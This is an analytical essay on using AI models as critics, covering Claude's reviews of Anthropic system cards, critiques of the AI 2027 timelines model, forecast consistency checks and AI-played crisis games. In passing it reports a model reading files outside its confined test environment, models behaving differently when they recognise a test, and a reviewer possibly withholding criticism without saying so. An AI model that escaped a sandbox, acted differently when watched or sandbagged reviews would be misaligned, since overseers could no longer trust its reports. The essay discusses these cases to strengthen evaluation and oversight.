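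This is the only one of the five reviews that mentions revisions made in response to it. Oddly, the sentence "We made revisions in response to this review" is in the review itself. Mythos 5 couldn't have known what Anthropic would do with its comments, so either it wrote the sentence in advance on Anthropic's behalf or someone added it afterwards. Anthropic does not list the revisions. The published section on pilot use puts overconfident claims first among staff complaints but gives no figures for them.

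Anthropic promised to study how its models work with other agents and to develop new measures of overconfidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, acknowledges in its introduction that the main behavioural tests cover multi-agent settings thinly. Mythos 5 had recommended acknowledging this limitation in the Opus 5 card in July.

In the Fable 5.1 review, Mythos 5 looked beyond Slack and found that the draft figures it checked matched the underlying data. It objected mainly to Anthropic's choice of what to report, citing two other incidents, a borderline result and blind spots in the tests. Anthropic replied that it needed outside partners' permission to describe the incidents and that the borderline result was small enough to be noise. It said staff discussions of the blind spots had mainly concerned behaviours too rare for any feasible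 number of tests to measure well, which it regards as an inherent limitation of such testing. A reader deciding how far to trust the tests would want to know about that limitation too.

Anthropic broadly agreed with four of the five reviews, which suggests that Claude's objections are usually valid, although the company was judging comments on its own work. The share of real problems that Claude catches is unknown. Anthropic is in an unusually good position to measure it, because it has internal records of what a complete draft should contain. Staff could delete a known concern, such as the speculation about graders, from a copy of the draft and see whether Claude notices the omission.

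### What staff believe and what the evidence supports

A report can match what its authors believe and still be wrong, as happened with Anthropic's earlier system cards. The cards included tests by Gray Swan, an outside security company, of how easily hidden instructions could hijack a model. Some results for the Claude 5 models were labelled "without thinking", meaning the model had answered without reasoning first. Gray Swan later discovered that the models had been able to reason in those runs.

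These results were not in the part of the card that Claude reviews, but the same kind of error could occur there. If staff believe a wrong label, the draft will match the internal discussions, so someone has to inspect the test settings to find the mistake.

In its prompt, Anthropic mainly asks the reviewer whether the draft matches the discussions. It also invites the reviewer to mention anything else that falls short, which leaves room to question the evidence. Mythos Preview did this when it pointed out that a test for training-gaming was missing. But a reviewer could answer the main question well without considering whether the tests were good enough.

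The internal record can also be incomplete, and searching Slack can't turn up an incident that nobody at Anthropic has heard of. When an outside partner tested Fable 5.1, the model read files outside the closed environment it was supposed to be confined to, in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its earlier results and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity, but acknowledges that outside evaluators caught it, along with more serious incidents in cybersecurity tests, when its own evaluations did not.

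The cybersecurity incidents also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the overall risk from misalignment. The estimate was "very low" in the Opus 5 card in July and "low" in the August risk report, which cited the uncertainty the incidents had created. A reviewer in July could have correctly confirmed that the staff considered the risk "very low".

Critics outside the company more often ask about the evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) examines the card for Mythos 5.2, focusing on the model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that this recognition had shaped a real choice, and found them in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

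As cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it recognises a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. If the recognition only makes it more cautious about harmless requests, the audit may exaggerate a different problem. Even if Anthropic reported the 43% accurately and in line with its internal discussions, that would not settle which of these is true.

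### METR's outside reviews

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. A risk report covers all the company's models and argues for an overall level of risk, whereas a system card describes one new model and how it changes that risk.

Outside review began with Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*. Anthropic sent a draft to METR and to an internal Stress-Testing Team. It let both read the passages it planned to keep from the public and asked them whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic edited the report in response, mainly to describe the existing situation more clearly.

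When a company withholds details, readers can't judge whether those details would have changed their minds. Claude's reviews have this problem too. An outside organisation that has seen the details can at least say whether the omission matters, and it has less reason to be lenient than the company's own staff or model.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, meaning AI that could do or greatly accelerate the work of large research teams. This finding is in effect another undercutting defeater, since the report's conclusion may still have been true.

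In its five reviews, Claude never found that the evidence failed to support a main conclusion of the assessment. Mythos Preview came closest with its point about training-gaming, but it described the draft as broadly accurate.

METR and Claude had different tasks, so this comparison can't show that METR is the better critic. METR examined whether an argument about overall risk held up, while Claude was mainly asked whether an account of one model's tests was fair. Claude's task also left out the question on which METR criticised Anthropic. In the Opus 4.8 card, for example, Claude reviewed only the alignment assessment, and the analysis of automated research is in a separate section.

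That analysis would be a sensible next document for Claude to review, because outsiders still dispute it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the latest card's coverage of the same threat under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Anthropic could ask Claude whether the evidence supports the conclusion and compare its answer with METR's answer on the same report.

### Can Claude judge Claude?

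*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the models that evaluated Opus 4.8 came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The essay concludes that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Mythos Preview's published review of the same assessment does not raise this objection.

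The assessment of Mythos 5 shows how many steps Claude models carry out:

- Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from training and rated how concerning they were.
- A version of Opus 4.8 without the usual safeguards, and Mythos 5 itself, ran about 2,900 test sessions in simulated situations.
- Mythos Preview scored those sessions.
- Mythos Preview then reviewed the draft assessment.

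Researchers also read the summaries and inspected at least hundreds of transcripts themselves, and the whole assessment took more than a hundred hours of expert time. But they could read only a small share of the material, and the models helped select which parts to read.

Suppose that all these models treat a certain kind of flattery as ordinary politeness. Mythos 5 flatters a simulated user, and the model running the session does not probe further. Mythos Preview gives the session a good score, so nobody mentions flattery on Slack. The final reviewer then finds that the draft agrees with the internal record, so all four steps appear to have gone well even though they missed the same flaw.

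Anthropic compared the results from the two models that ran the sessions and found that they generally agreed. Switching from one to the other would never have reversed a significant difference between two of the models Anthropic was testing. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on the quirks of one Claude model, but it can't rule out a blind spot that both share.

Anthropic has also measured self-preference bias, a model's tendency to judge text more favourably when that model or one from the same family wrote it. The test compares the scores a model gives transcripts when it believes Claude wrote them with the scores it gives otherwise. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, reports a bias of less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 was in between.

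The result for Mythos Preview is reassuring because that model wrote three of the five reviews. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, making it the first model since Opus 4.7 to show this bias. This implies that the test found no such leniency in Mythos 5, which wrote the other two reviews. Anthropic should repeat the test for every model it uses as a reviewer, since newer models are not necessarily less biased.

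The test measures favouritism towards a name, so it doesn't address the same-family objection, which is about shared judgement. If human experts would give a transcript 4 out of 10 and Mythos Preview gives it 7 with or without Claude's name, the measured bias is zero even though the score is three points too high. A model might also recognise Claude's writing without a label, so its unlabelled score could already include some favouritism.

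Outside testers are a better answer to the objection. The Opus 4.8 card includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs, and the Fable 5.1 incident shows that outsiders can find what Anthropic's own evaluations miss. Outsiders make mistakes too, as Gray Swan did with its labels, but they are less likely to make the same ones as Anthropic. A reviewing model might also deliberately hold back in safety work, and a model that withheld criticism could not be relied on to report doing so. Outside tests such as the Institute's are more valuable for that reason.

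Anthropic could also add a reviewer from another model family. Sending its internal discussions to a competitor's model would be hard to justify, but the company could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Such a model would probably be less capable than Mythos 5 and might find fewer problems overall, but it would be worth using if it found different ones. It would not remove every shared blind spot, since all the systems in Litvak's test on psychology papers missed the same seven errors.

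## Testing AI forecasts: AI 2027 and checks for consistency

When Claude reviewed Anthropic's assessments, it could compare each draft with records of completed tests. The events in a forecast haven't happened yet, so a critic has to examine how the forecasters arrived at their numbers. *AI 2027* is a good example because AI Futures published its calculations and code along with the story, and several outsiders criticized them in detail.

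The calculations include a timelines model, a simulation that estimates when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. A critic can question the model's equations, its parameters (the numbers the forecasters put into them), the data behind those numbers, or the story based on the results.

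### How the timelines model worked

The simpler of the model's two methods extends a trend METR measured in AI's time horizon. An AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds at 80% of the programming tasks that take a person 15 minutes. AI Futures started from a 15-minute horizon in 2025 and calculated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. One of its two main forecasters set the required length at ten years, and the other at a month and a half.

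Most of the simulated futures followed one of two growth curves. On the exponential curve, every doubling of the horizon takes the same time. On the superexponential curve, as AI Futures called it, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. AI Futures gave this curve a weight of 45%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 4.1 and the third about 3.6, so the horizon grows from 15 minutes to two hours in about a year.

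In general, if the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take

*T* + *Tr* + *Tr*² + … = *T* / (1 − *r*)

months. With *T* = 4.5 and *r* = 0.9, the total is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The simulation then brought the dates forward on both curves, because AI Futures expected better AI to speed up AI research.

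### What the critics found

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. One objection is that the formula doesn't contain the starting horizon. Peter Johnson, another critic, had already changed that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and half of the simulated futures still had superhuman coders by 2035. On the superexponential curve, an AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds takes 44 months to reach about 15 minutes, then one more month to reach an infinite horizon.

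AI Futures answered in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that a forecaster should not change the starting horizon alone. It thinks doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so a forecaster who starts with a much weaker AI should also start with a much longer doubling time. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but titotal also objected that AI Futures had given little reason for the 10% figure and had treated it as certain. By the same formula, 5% would give 90 months instead of 45, and 15% would give 30. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, included uncertainty about the 10% figure in an updated model.

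METR had measured only 11 AI models, too few to determine which curve the trend followed. titotal fitted two curves to these measurements, and both fitted almost equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months. AI Futures agreed with this point and said that the AI Futures blog would have been a suitable place for it.

AI Futures dropped one of its original arguments for superexponential growth after it turned out to support the opposite conclusion. The argument noted that companies used to wait longer before releasing a finished model. Suppose a company finished one model in January and released it seven months later, then finished the next model the following January and released it after one month. The models were finished a year apart but released only six months apart, so the release dates make progress look faster than it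 was.

titotal also exposed a mistake in the code by running the simulation backwards. The simulation multiplies the speed of AI research by a factor that rises from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when superhuman coders arrive, on Lifland's estimates. Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed, which is the factor minus one, but the code interpolated the whole factor. Halfway through, it gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1, when the intended method gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9. For 2022 the code implied a factor of about 0.6, as if AI tools had slowed researchers down.

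Other objections were that the published text did not match the code. The model's second method starts from a forecast of when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the code used dates the forecasters had entered by hand. AI Futures replied that they had used the curve as a starting point and adjusted it by judgement, and agreed to make this clearer.

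AI Futures had also published a graph of time horizon growth that was not generated by the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The forecast looks more accurate when judged by the model than by the graph. When AI Futures graded its predictions for 2025, time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run, but only 0.66 times the graph's pace.

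titotal made a mistake too, accusing the write-up of omitting a parameter that was in one of its tables, and later apologised. Human critics can also invent flaws.

### What AI Futures changed

AI Futures paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Fixing the interpolation mistake made Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. All the corrections together, including a few that AI Futures found itself, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

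AI Futures called changes of this size normal in a young field. They are still large for a forecast that hundreds of people had reviewed, though some saw only parts of it. A reader can find one flaw in a complicated forecast and miss others. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its writer had experimented with the code and found the superexponential curve suspicious enough to set its probability to about zero, but had missed many of the problems titotal described.

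The two sides still disagree about the curve, partly because people mean different things by a time horizon. AI Futures measures a task by how long it takes a person. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would then have an infinite horizon, and if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. Others use the horizon to measure a task's inherent difficulty, and to them an infinite horizon makes little sense because some task will always be too hard. AI Futures concluded that it should have given superexponential growth a higher probability than its original 45%.

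titotal also thinks people should not base life decisions on a shaky model. AI Futures replies that someone choosing whether to go to law school has to make some assumption about when AI will transform work, and that ignoring the question amounts to assuming the change is far off. I think both have a point, because a rough model can be better than an unexamined guess, but readers need to know which of its numbers are guesses.

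By August 2026, AI Futures had itself become more critical of the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which time horizon, if any, would correspond to fully automated programming, and forecasters who disagreed about the superexponential trend could arrive at very different dates. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

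### Objections to the story

The AI 2027 story would be open to criticism even if its model were correct. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* objects that the story assumes higher benchmark scores will make AI more useful in practice, and that this will greatly speed up research. This is an undercutting defeater, because research could speed up much less than predicted even if all the predicted scores were right.

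Steve Newman questioned how much AI would speed up the research. AI Futures estimated that reaching superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help, but only about a year with it. Newman put the required speed-up at 250 times and argued that every part of the research would have to get faster by about that much. If even 1% of the work stayed at its old speed, the research as a whole could be at most 100 times as fast.

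The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt argued that once AI is better than the best human researchers at everything, no task has to wait for a person. The remaining possible bottleneck is the computing power needed for experiments, and Newman would have to show that better researchers could not get around that limit. This narrows the dispute to how much more a superhuman researcher could learn from the same computers.

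Another critic, Yitzi, wrote an alternative story in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay AI. The AI Futures Project replied that each such event is unlikely, but that at least one may well happen. If three such shocks were independent and each had a 30% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all three would be 0.7³, or about 34%.

A story that leaves out every unlikely delay will tend to be too fast. This is one reason *AI 2027* could depict 2027, the year its authors considered most likely, while their median dates were somewhat later. A critic who treats the story's date as a median misreads the forecast.

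Wei Dai, another reader, asked why the story's AI does nothing when its developers discover that it is working against them, even though it should have expected them to find out. Kokotajlo, who had considered this objection before publication, called it a good one but gave several reasons why the AI might not act. Playing the scene out with someone in the AI's role could raise the same kind of question.

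### What an AI critic could have found

Nobody appears to have published an AI model's review of *AI 2027* or its code, so the table below is an inference from how AI critics have done on other code and papers, not the result of a test.

| Flaw | What a critic would need | Prospects for an AI critic |
|---|---|---|
| The graph's caption says 15% and the model uses 10% | The text and the code | Good, because two numbers conflict |
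| The code does not use the fitted RE-Bench curve | The text and the code | Good, if it traces where each number comes from |
| The argument about release delays points the wrong way | The text | Fair, because it takes a few steps of reasoning |
| The starting horizon does not affect the date of infinity | The equation, or a run with an extreme value | Good, if it thinks of trying this |
| AI tools seem to have slowed research in 2022 | A backward run, and an idea of what really happened | Fair, if it can run code |
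| Growth may not be superexponential | Evidence that does not exist yet | It can raise the doubt but not settle it |

The mistake that moved the date by nine months became visible when titotal used the simulation in a way its makers had not, rather than through a contradiction in the text. To find such mistakes with an AI critic, a user should let it run the code and tell it to try extreme values, remove one assumption at a time, and compare what the model implies about the past with what happened.

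The nearest published tool is RoastMyPost, which checks essays and blog posts with AI. *Announcing RoastMyPost* says that the tool's Forecast Check finds predictions with a percentage attached, turns each into a precise yes-or-no question and sends it to an AI forecasting system that searches the web. The check then flags any prediction that differs greatly from the AI's answer. It would miss most of *AI 2027*, where the main result is a range of dates. Another check looks for logical fallacies but, according to the announcement, is overly critical and sometimes misses important context.

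A newly published forecast would be a better test of an AI critic than *AI 2027*, because current models' training data may already include human critiques of *AI 2027*.

### Checking probabilities against each other

Conflicting probabilities can reveal flaws in a forecast even to someone who knows nothing about the subject. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents an automatic test for such conflicts, designed to evaluate AI forecasters without waiting for the outcomes. The system generates questions about the future, builds logically related questions from them, collects the forecaster's probability for each, and measures how badly the answers conflict.

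They measure the conflict by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose an AI gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, and will buy or sell bets at those odds. The trader sells it one ticket on each party for 60 cents, and each ticket pays $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the profit is at least 20 cents whoever wins.

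Conflicts are harder to spot when one event depends on another. Suppose a forecaster makes three statements:

- There is a 50% chance that a company automates its programming by 2028 (A).
- If it does, there is a 60% chance that the government restricts its AI (B).
- There is a 40% chance that both happen.

The rule for combining the first two is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3,

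so the stated 40% is incoherent. A trader could exploit this in three steps:

1. Buy a bet on B for 60 cents. It pays $1 if A and B both happen and nothing if only A happens, and the forecaster refunds the 60 cents if A does not happen.
2. Sell the forecaster a ticket that pays 60 cents if A does not happen. At the forecaster's odds it costs 30 cents, and it cancels out the refund.
3. Sell the forecaster a ticket that pays $1 if A and B both happen, for 40 cents.

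The first two steps cost 30 cents and produce the same payoff that the trader sells in the third step for 40 cents, so the trader makes 10 cents whatever happens.

This check proves that the numbers conflict, but not which one is wrong. The forecaster could lower the 40% to 30%, raise the 60% to 80%, or raise the 50% to about 67%. An AI critic should report the conflict and ask the forecaster which of the three numbers they are least confident in. If it just recalculates the last number, it may change the only one the forecaster had thought about carefully.

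Paleka and colleagues also compared consistency with later accuracy, which they measured with the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Consistency was correlated with better Brier scores, so it can help people compare AI forecasters before the outcomes are known, but it can't show that a particular forecast is right.

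### Coherent forecasts that are wrong

A second forecaster might put A at 90%, B given A at 90% and both at 81%, which is coherent. If A and B do not both happen, this forecaster's Brier score for the 81% forecast is 0.81², or about 0.66. The incoherent forecaster who said 40% gets 0.16, which is much better.

The same problem arises with *AI 2027*. Its timelines model calculates probabilities by counting how many simulated futures reach a milestone by a given date. Probabilities counted from the same set of futures can't contradict each other, however bad the equations are. The model's forecasts were coherent both before and after corrections lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from 55% to 30%. A consistency check of its output would have found none of the flaws described above.

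Checks are more useful when they compare the output with what the forecasters say elsewhere. The backward run implied that AI had made AI research about 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had written that AI tools had made progress only 3–30% faster. titotal found a similar conflict in the second method, where a later step assumes that the time horizon doubles every three months, although the model's own superexponential curve would by then have cut the doubling time to little more than one month. An AI critic could look for such conflicts by listing every number in a forecast and working out what each one implies about the others.

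### AI assistants for human forecasters

An AI can also help people while they are making a forecast. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) gave people one of three assistants. The first was GPT-4 Turbo, told to act as a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The second was the same model, told to give deliberately poor, "noisy" forecasting advice. The third was a weaker model that offered no forecasts of its own.

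People with either version of GPT-4 Turbo made significantly more accurate forecasts than those with the weaker model. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people with the good assistant and those with the deliberately flawed one. People may have ignored the bad advice, or any detailed answer may have prompted them to think harder. The stronger model may also have been useful despite its instructions. The comparison group's model was weaker and also gave no forecasts, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

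People who use an AI critic can make better forecasts even if its advice is poor, so anyone who judges the critic by their improvement also has to check its objections.

Later research suggests that the benefit depends on the setting. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reviews several studies in business. In one, a bakery that used AI to predict the next day's sales made better forecasts and wasted less, but sold less overall. In a large experiment on retail demand, AI alone did best for short-term forecasts under high uncertainty, while people working with AI did better in stable markets over longer periods. An argument about AI in 2030 involves both high uncertainty and a long period, so neither retail result fully applies.

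The same review cites Fügener and colleagues' finding that AI advice can make individuals more accurate but a crowd less accurate. Suppose the correct answer is 60%, and two forecasters say 30% and 90%. Each is off by 30 points, but their average is exactly right. If an AI persuades both to say 70%, each is off by only 10 points, but their average is now off by 10 points too. A team should therefore write down its own forecasts before anyone consults an AI.

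*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes ways to make an AI's errors differ from people's. In one, the AI makes its own estimate, predicts whether human forecasts are too high or too low, and adjusts its estimate in the opposite direction. In another, the AI is instructed to aim for errors that are negatively correlated with human ones. An AI critic could use the first method to warn forecasters about a likely bias, but it would make their forecasts worse if it guessed the direction wrong.

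### How good AI forecasters are

A tool like RoastMyPost's Forecast Check is only as reliable as the forecasts it uses for comparison. In May 2025, the forecasting platform Metaculus titled a report on its AI benchmark "Pro forecasters crush bots", a result listed in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system. AI forecasters have improved a lot since then. Vivalt (2026) writes in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* that AI has been doing better than humans at forecasting geopolitical events. Vivalt cites work by the Forecasting Research Institute but does not say whether these humans were superforecasters, who are much harder to beat than people in general.

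People are also starting to build such systems as a job. *Programming Prescience* (2026) studied the builders of forecasting bots and describes their work as research, reasoning and evaluation. Evaluation is difficult because a bot's training data may already contain the answer to a question about the past. Vivalt addressed this by using economics papers that first appeared in 2026, after GPT-5.5's reported knowledge cutoff of December 2025, and used still later papers for newer models.

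An AI can forecast accurately without being good at finding flaws in other people's forecasts. If a report puts the chance of an event at 70% and the AI's estimate is 40%, the author learns that they disagree, but not which assumption to reconsider. AI forecasters have also shown their skill mostly on questions that are resolved soon enough to score. Those results are weaker evidence of how well they can forecast a chain of events lasting several years, in which each step changes the next.

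### Do critics reject fast forecasts too easily?

Human forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

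| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Benjamin Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

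Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. The misses on test scores, time horizons and revenue are related, because the same advances in AI raised all three, so they are weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of unrelated misses would be.

Benjamin Todd traced part of the error to how people extrapolate. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects another two-point gain from 10% will predict 12% rather than 20%. An AI critic could easily check for this mistake, but it could also easily make the same mistake itself.

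AI critics may reject fast forecasts too readily, but this is only an inference, because Benjamin Todd scored only people. One reason to suspect it is that AI models learn from text that largely reflects those human expectations. Another is that their training data stops at a fixed date. Without a web search, the most GPT-5.5 could have had to go on was that AI had reached 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. It might have rejected a forecast of over 90% by the following September as absurd, although that forecast would have been correct.

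The bias could also run the other way, because a critic that reads a confident story full of technical detail might find rapid progress more plausible than it should. *AI 2027* mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. In July 2026, AI Futures estimated the actual pace at about 75% of the predicted one, up from its earlier estimate of 65%, though revenue had grown slightly faster than predicted.

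Researchers could measure the bias by giving an AI critic two versions of a forecast that differ only in their dates, using questions about events after the critic's training cutoff. If the critic raises more serious objections to the early version on questions where the early date turned out to be right, it leans towards slow forecasts. Until someone publishes such a comparison, a user can at least give the critic recent results and ask it to argue separately that the forecast is too fast and that it is too slow.

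### The November 2026 update

Even forecasters who expected fast progress can be surprised by its speed. In early November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

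All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

The code did contain a mistake, and correcting it moved the forecast later. New evidence then moved the forecast earlier again, but that update doesn't show that titotal was wrong. Nobody knows yet when the milestone will come, and an objection can be sound even if fixing the flaw makes a forecast less accurate, because another error may have been offsetting the flaw.

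The new forecast uses several methods, most of which point to 2027. Extrapolating AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, for example, while the speed-up reported by staff gives mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also ran their full simulation and kept only the futures that matched the speed-up of 1.7, which gave a median of February 2027. But they call METR's report their biggest single source of evidence, and some of the methods depend on it directly, so the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems.

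METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, if AI were still responsible for 80% of the acceleration, its own contribution would be a little over 1.2 times. The forecasters used 1.2 for May 2026 in one version of their simulation, so AI's contribution would hardly have grown in six months. A critic of the update should first ask how much later the forecast dates become in that case. Lifland and colleagues wrote the post quickly and asked readers to correct any mistakes, so it is suitable for testing an AI critic that has not seen anyone else's objections.

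## Playing crises and AI scenarios out with AI participants

A plan can fail because others react to it in ways its author did not expect. Researchers can look for such reactions by giving AI models the roles of governments, companies or AI systems and letting events unfold over several turns.

Suppose an official proposes that the United States and China pause AI development and let inspectors into each other's data centres. In a game to test the proposal, two models play the governments and a third plays an American AI company. On the third turn, the company moves its work to a data centre in a country that has not signed the agreement. The official can then check whether the draft agreement covers data centres abroad. A game is much less suited to estimating how likely the pause is to collapse.

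### One turn, step by step

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gives the full rules of a game in which two AI models lead rival nuclear powers. In one match with a limit of 12 turns, Claude Sonnet 4 was playing GPT-5.2. By turn 11, Claude was almost four points ahead in territory and needed five to win outright. The turn went like this:

1. Each model received a briefing on the crisis, its leader's character, both sides' forces, and what its opponent had announced and done over the last five turns.
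2. Each model privately assessed the situation. Claude thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking, because GPT-5.2 had recently made a nuclear threat and not carried it out.
3. Each model predicted its opponent's next action. Claude expected a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion.
4. Each model announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities unless Claude surrendered.
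5. A program revealed both actions and applied fixed rules. The side that escalates further gains territory, and fighting wears down both sides' forces. Nuclear-level actions also carry a 5–15% risk of an accident that makes them more severe, and only the side that has the accident knows it was one.

GPT-5.2 won outright. Claude's private assessment suggests why Claude was unprepared, the kind of detail a plan's author would want. But Payne acknowledges that a model's stated reasons may not be what led to its choice.

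The referee in this game is a program. Other designs use an AI model, which can rule on moves nobody anticipated, but every player then has to accept its misjudgements as facts in the game.

### Scenario scrutiny

Scenario scrutiny, the AI Futures Project's method of writing out how a plan would unfold, can be done without a game. According to AI Futures, many AI policies turn out not to work when their authors try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better.

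A story in which the United States beats China in a race to build human-level AI has to describe what the country does with its lead, and someone who has only thought about winning may have no answer. Retraining workers worked for earlier technologies because there were other jobs to move to, but in a story where AI has taken people's jobs, AI may learn those other jobs too.

A third example is a law that makes AI developers liable for harm. AI Futures imagines a company that is two months ahead of a Chinese rival and does not know whether its best AI is working against it. The company would lose its lead if it stopped using the AI, and liability hardly affects its decision about whether to stop. A supporter of the law could fairly reply that it is meant for other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI, and AI Futures accepts this. The two sides would then at least know that they disagree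 about which danger matters most.

AI Futures also recommends asking whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that every party has already done what best serves its interests. A treaty that both countries would benefit from breaking fails this test unless the story explains why they keep it.

One reader objected on the AI Futures Project's blog that real leaders often act on ego or whim. The reply was that a plan may rely on a leader behaving irrationally, but its author should then argue that the leader will behave that way. Another reader pointed out that every scenario includes unstated assumptions about who has the authority to decide, and that many policies fail because nobody has the power to enforce them.

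AI Futures treats a plausible story as a minimum requirement for considering a proposal. It also advises testing policies in many different futures. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five for this purpose, each with two endings.

AI Futures runs a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based game in which each participant follows the incentives of an assigned role. It values the exercise because the resulting scenarios are roughly in equilibrium. It does not mention using AI participants. AI models could fill the roles, but published examples of an AI-risk exercise played this way are hard to find. *AgentBnB* (2025) adds AI agents to a tabletop exercise about cyberattacks.

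The closest experiment is probably *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which models play two to five companies racing to develop AI. Each company can work slowly and safely, or go faster and risk losing its final reward. Before interpreting any moves, the researchers checked whether the models understood the game. Some could recite the rules but had trouble tracking the state of play or calculating expected rewards. A model that has lost track of who is ahead might make a reckless move by mistake, and a policymaker could misread the move as evidence that racing companies will ignore safety.

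### Early experiments with AI players

Most research on AI players concerns war. In each game in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could send messages and take up to three of 27 kinds of action, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. GPT-3.5 acted as referee and described the consequences. The team tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times, for 150 games.

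None of the models significantly de-escalated during a game, and all of them built up their armed forces although they could have disarmed. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat occasionally launched nuclear attacks, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. With GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, about 7% of all actions were nuclear.

The team scored each action, from −2 for a de-escalating action to 60 for a nuclear one, and added up each country's scores each day. These totals can be misleading. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama-2-Chat 4.4, although Llama-2-Chat used violence and nuclear weapons and GPT-4 used neither. GPT-4 scored higher because it took many more mildly hostile actions. Someone using such a game to compare two plans should therefore look at which actions were taken as well as the total.

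Even that peaceful scenario was not entirely neutral, because the briefings gave some countries the goal of overturning the world order. Rivera and colleagues warned that such details probably affected the results, and they tested only a few variations. The models date from 2023, so their exact rates are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the design. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted it to study legal risk and moral harm.

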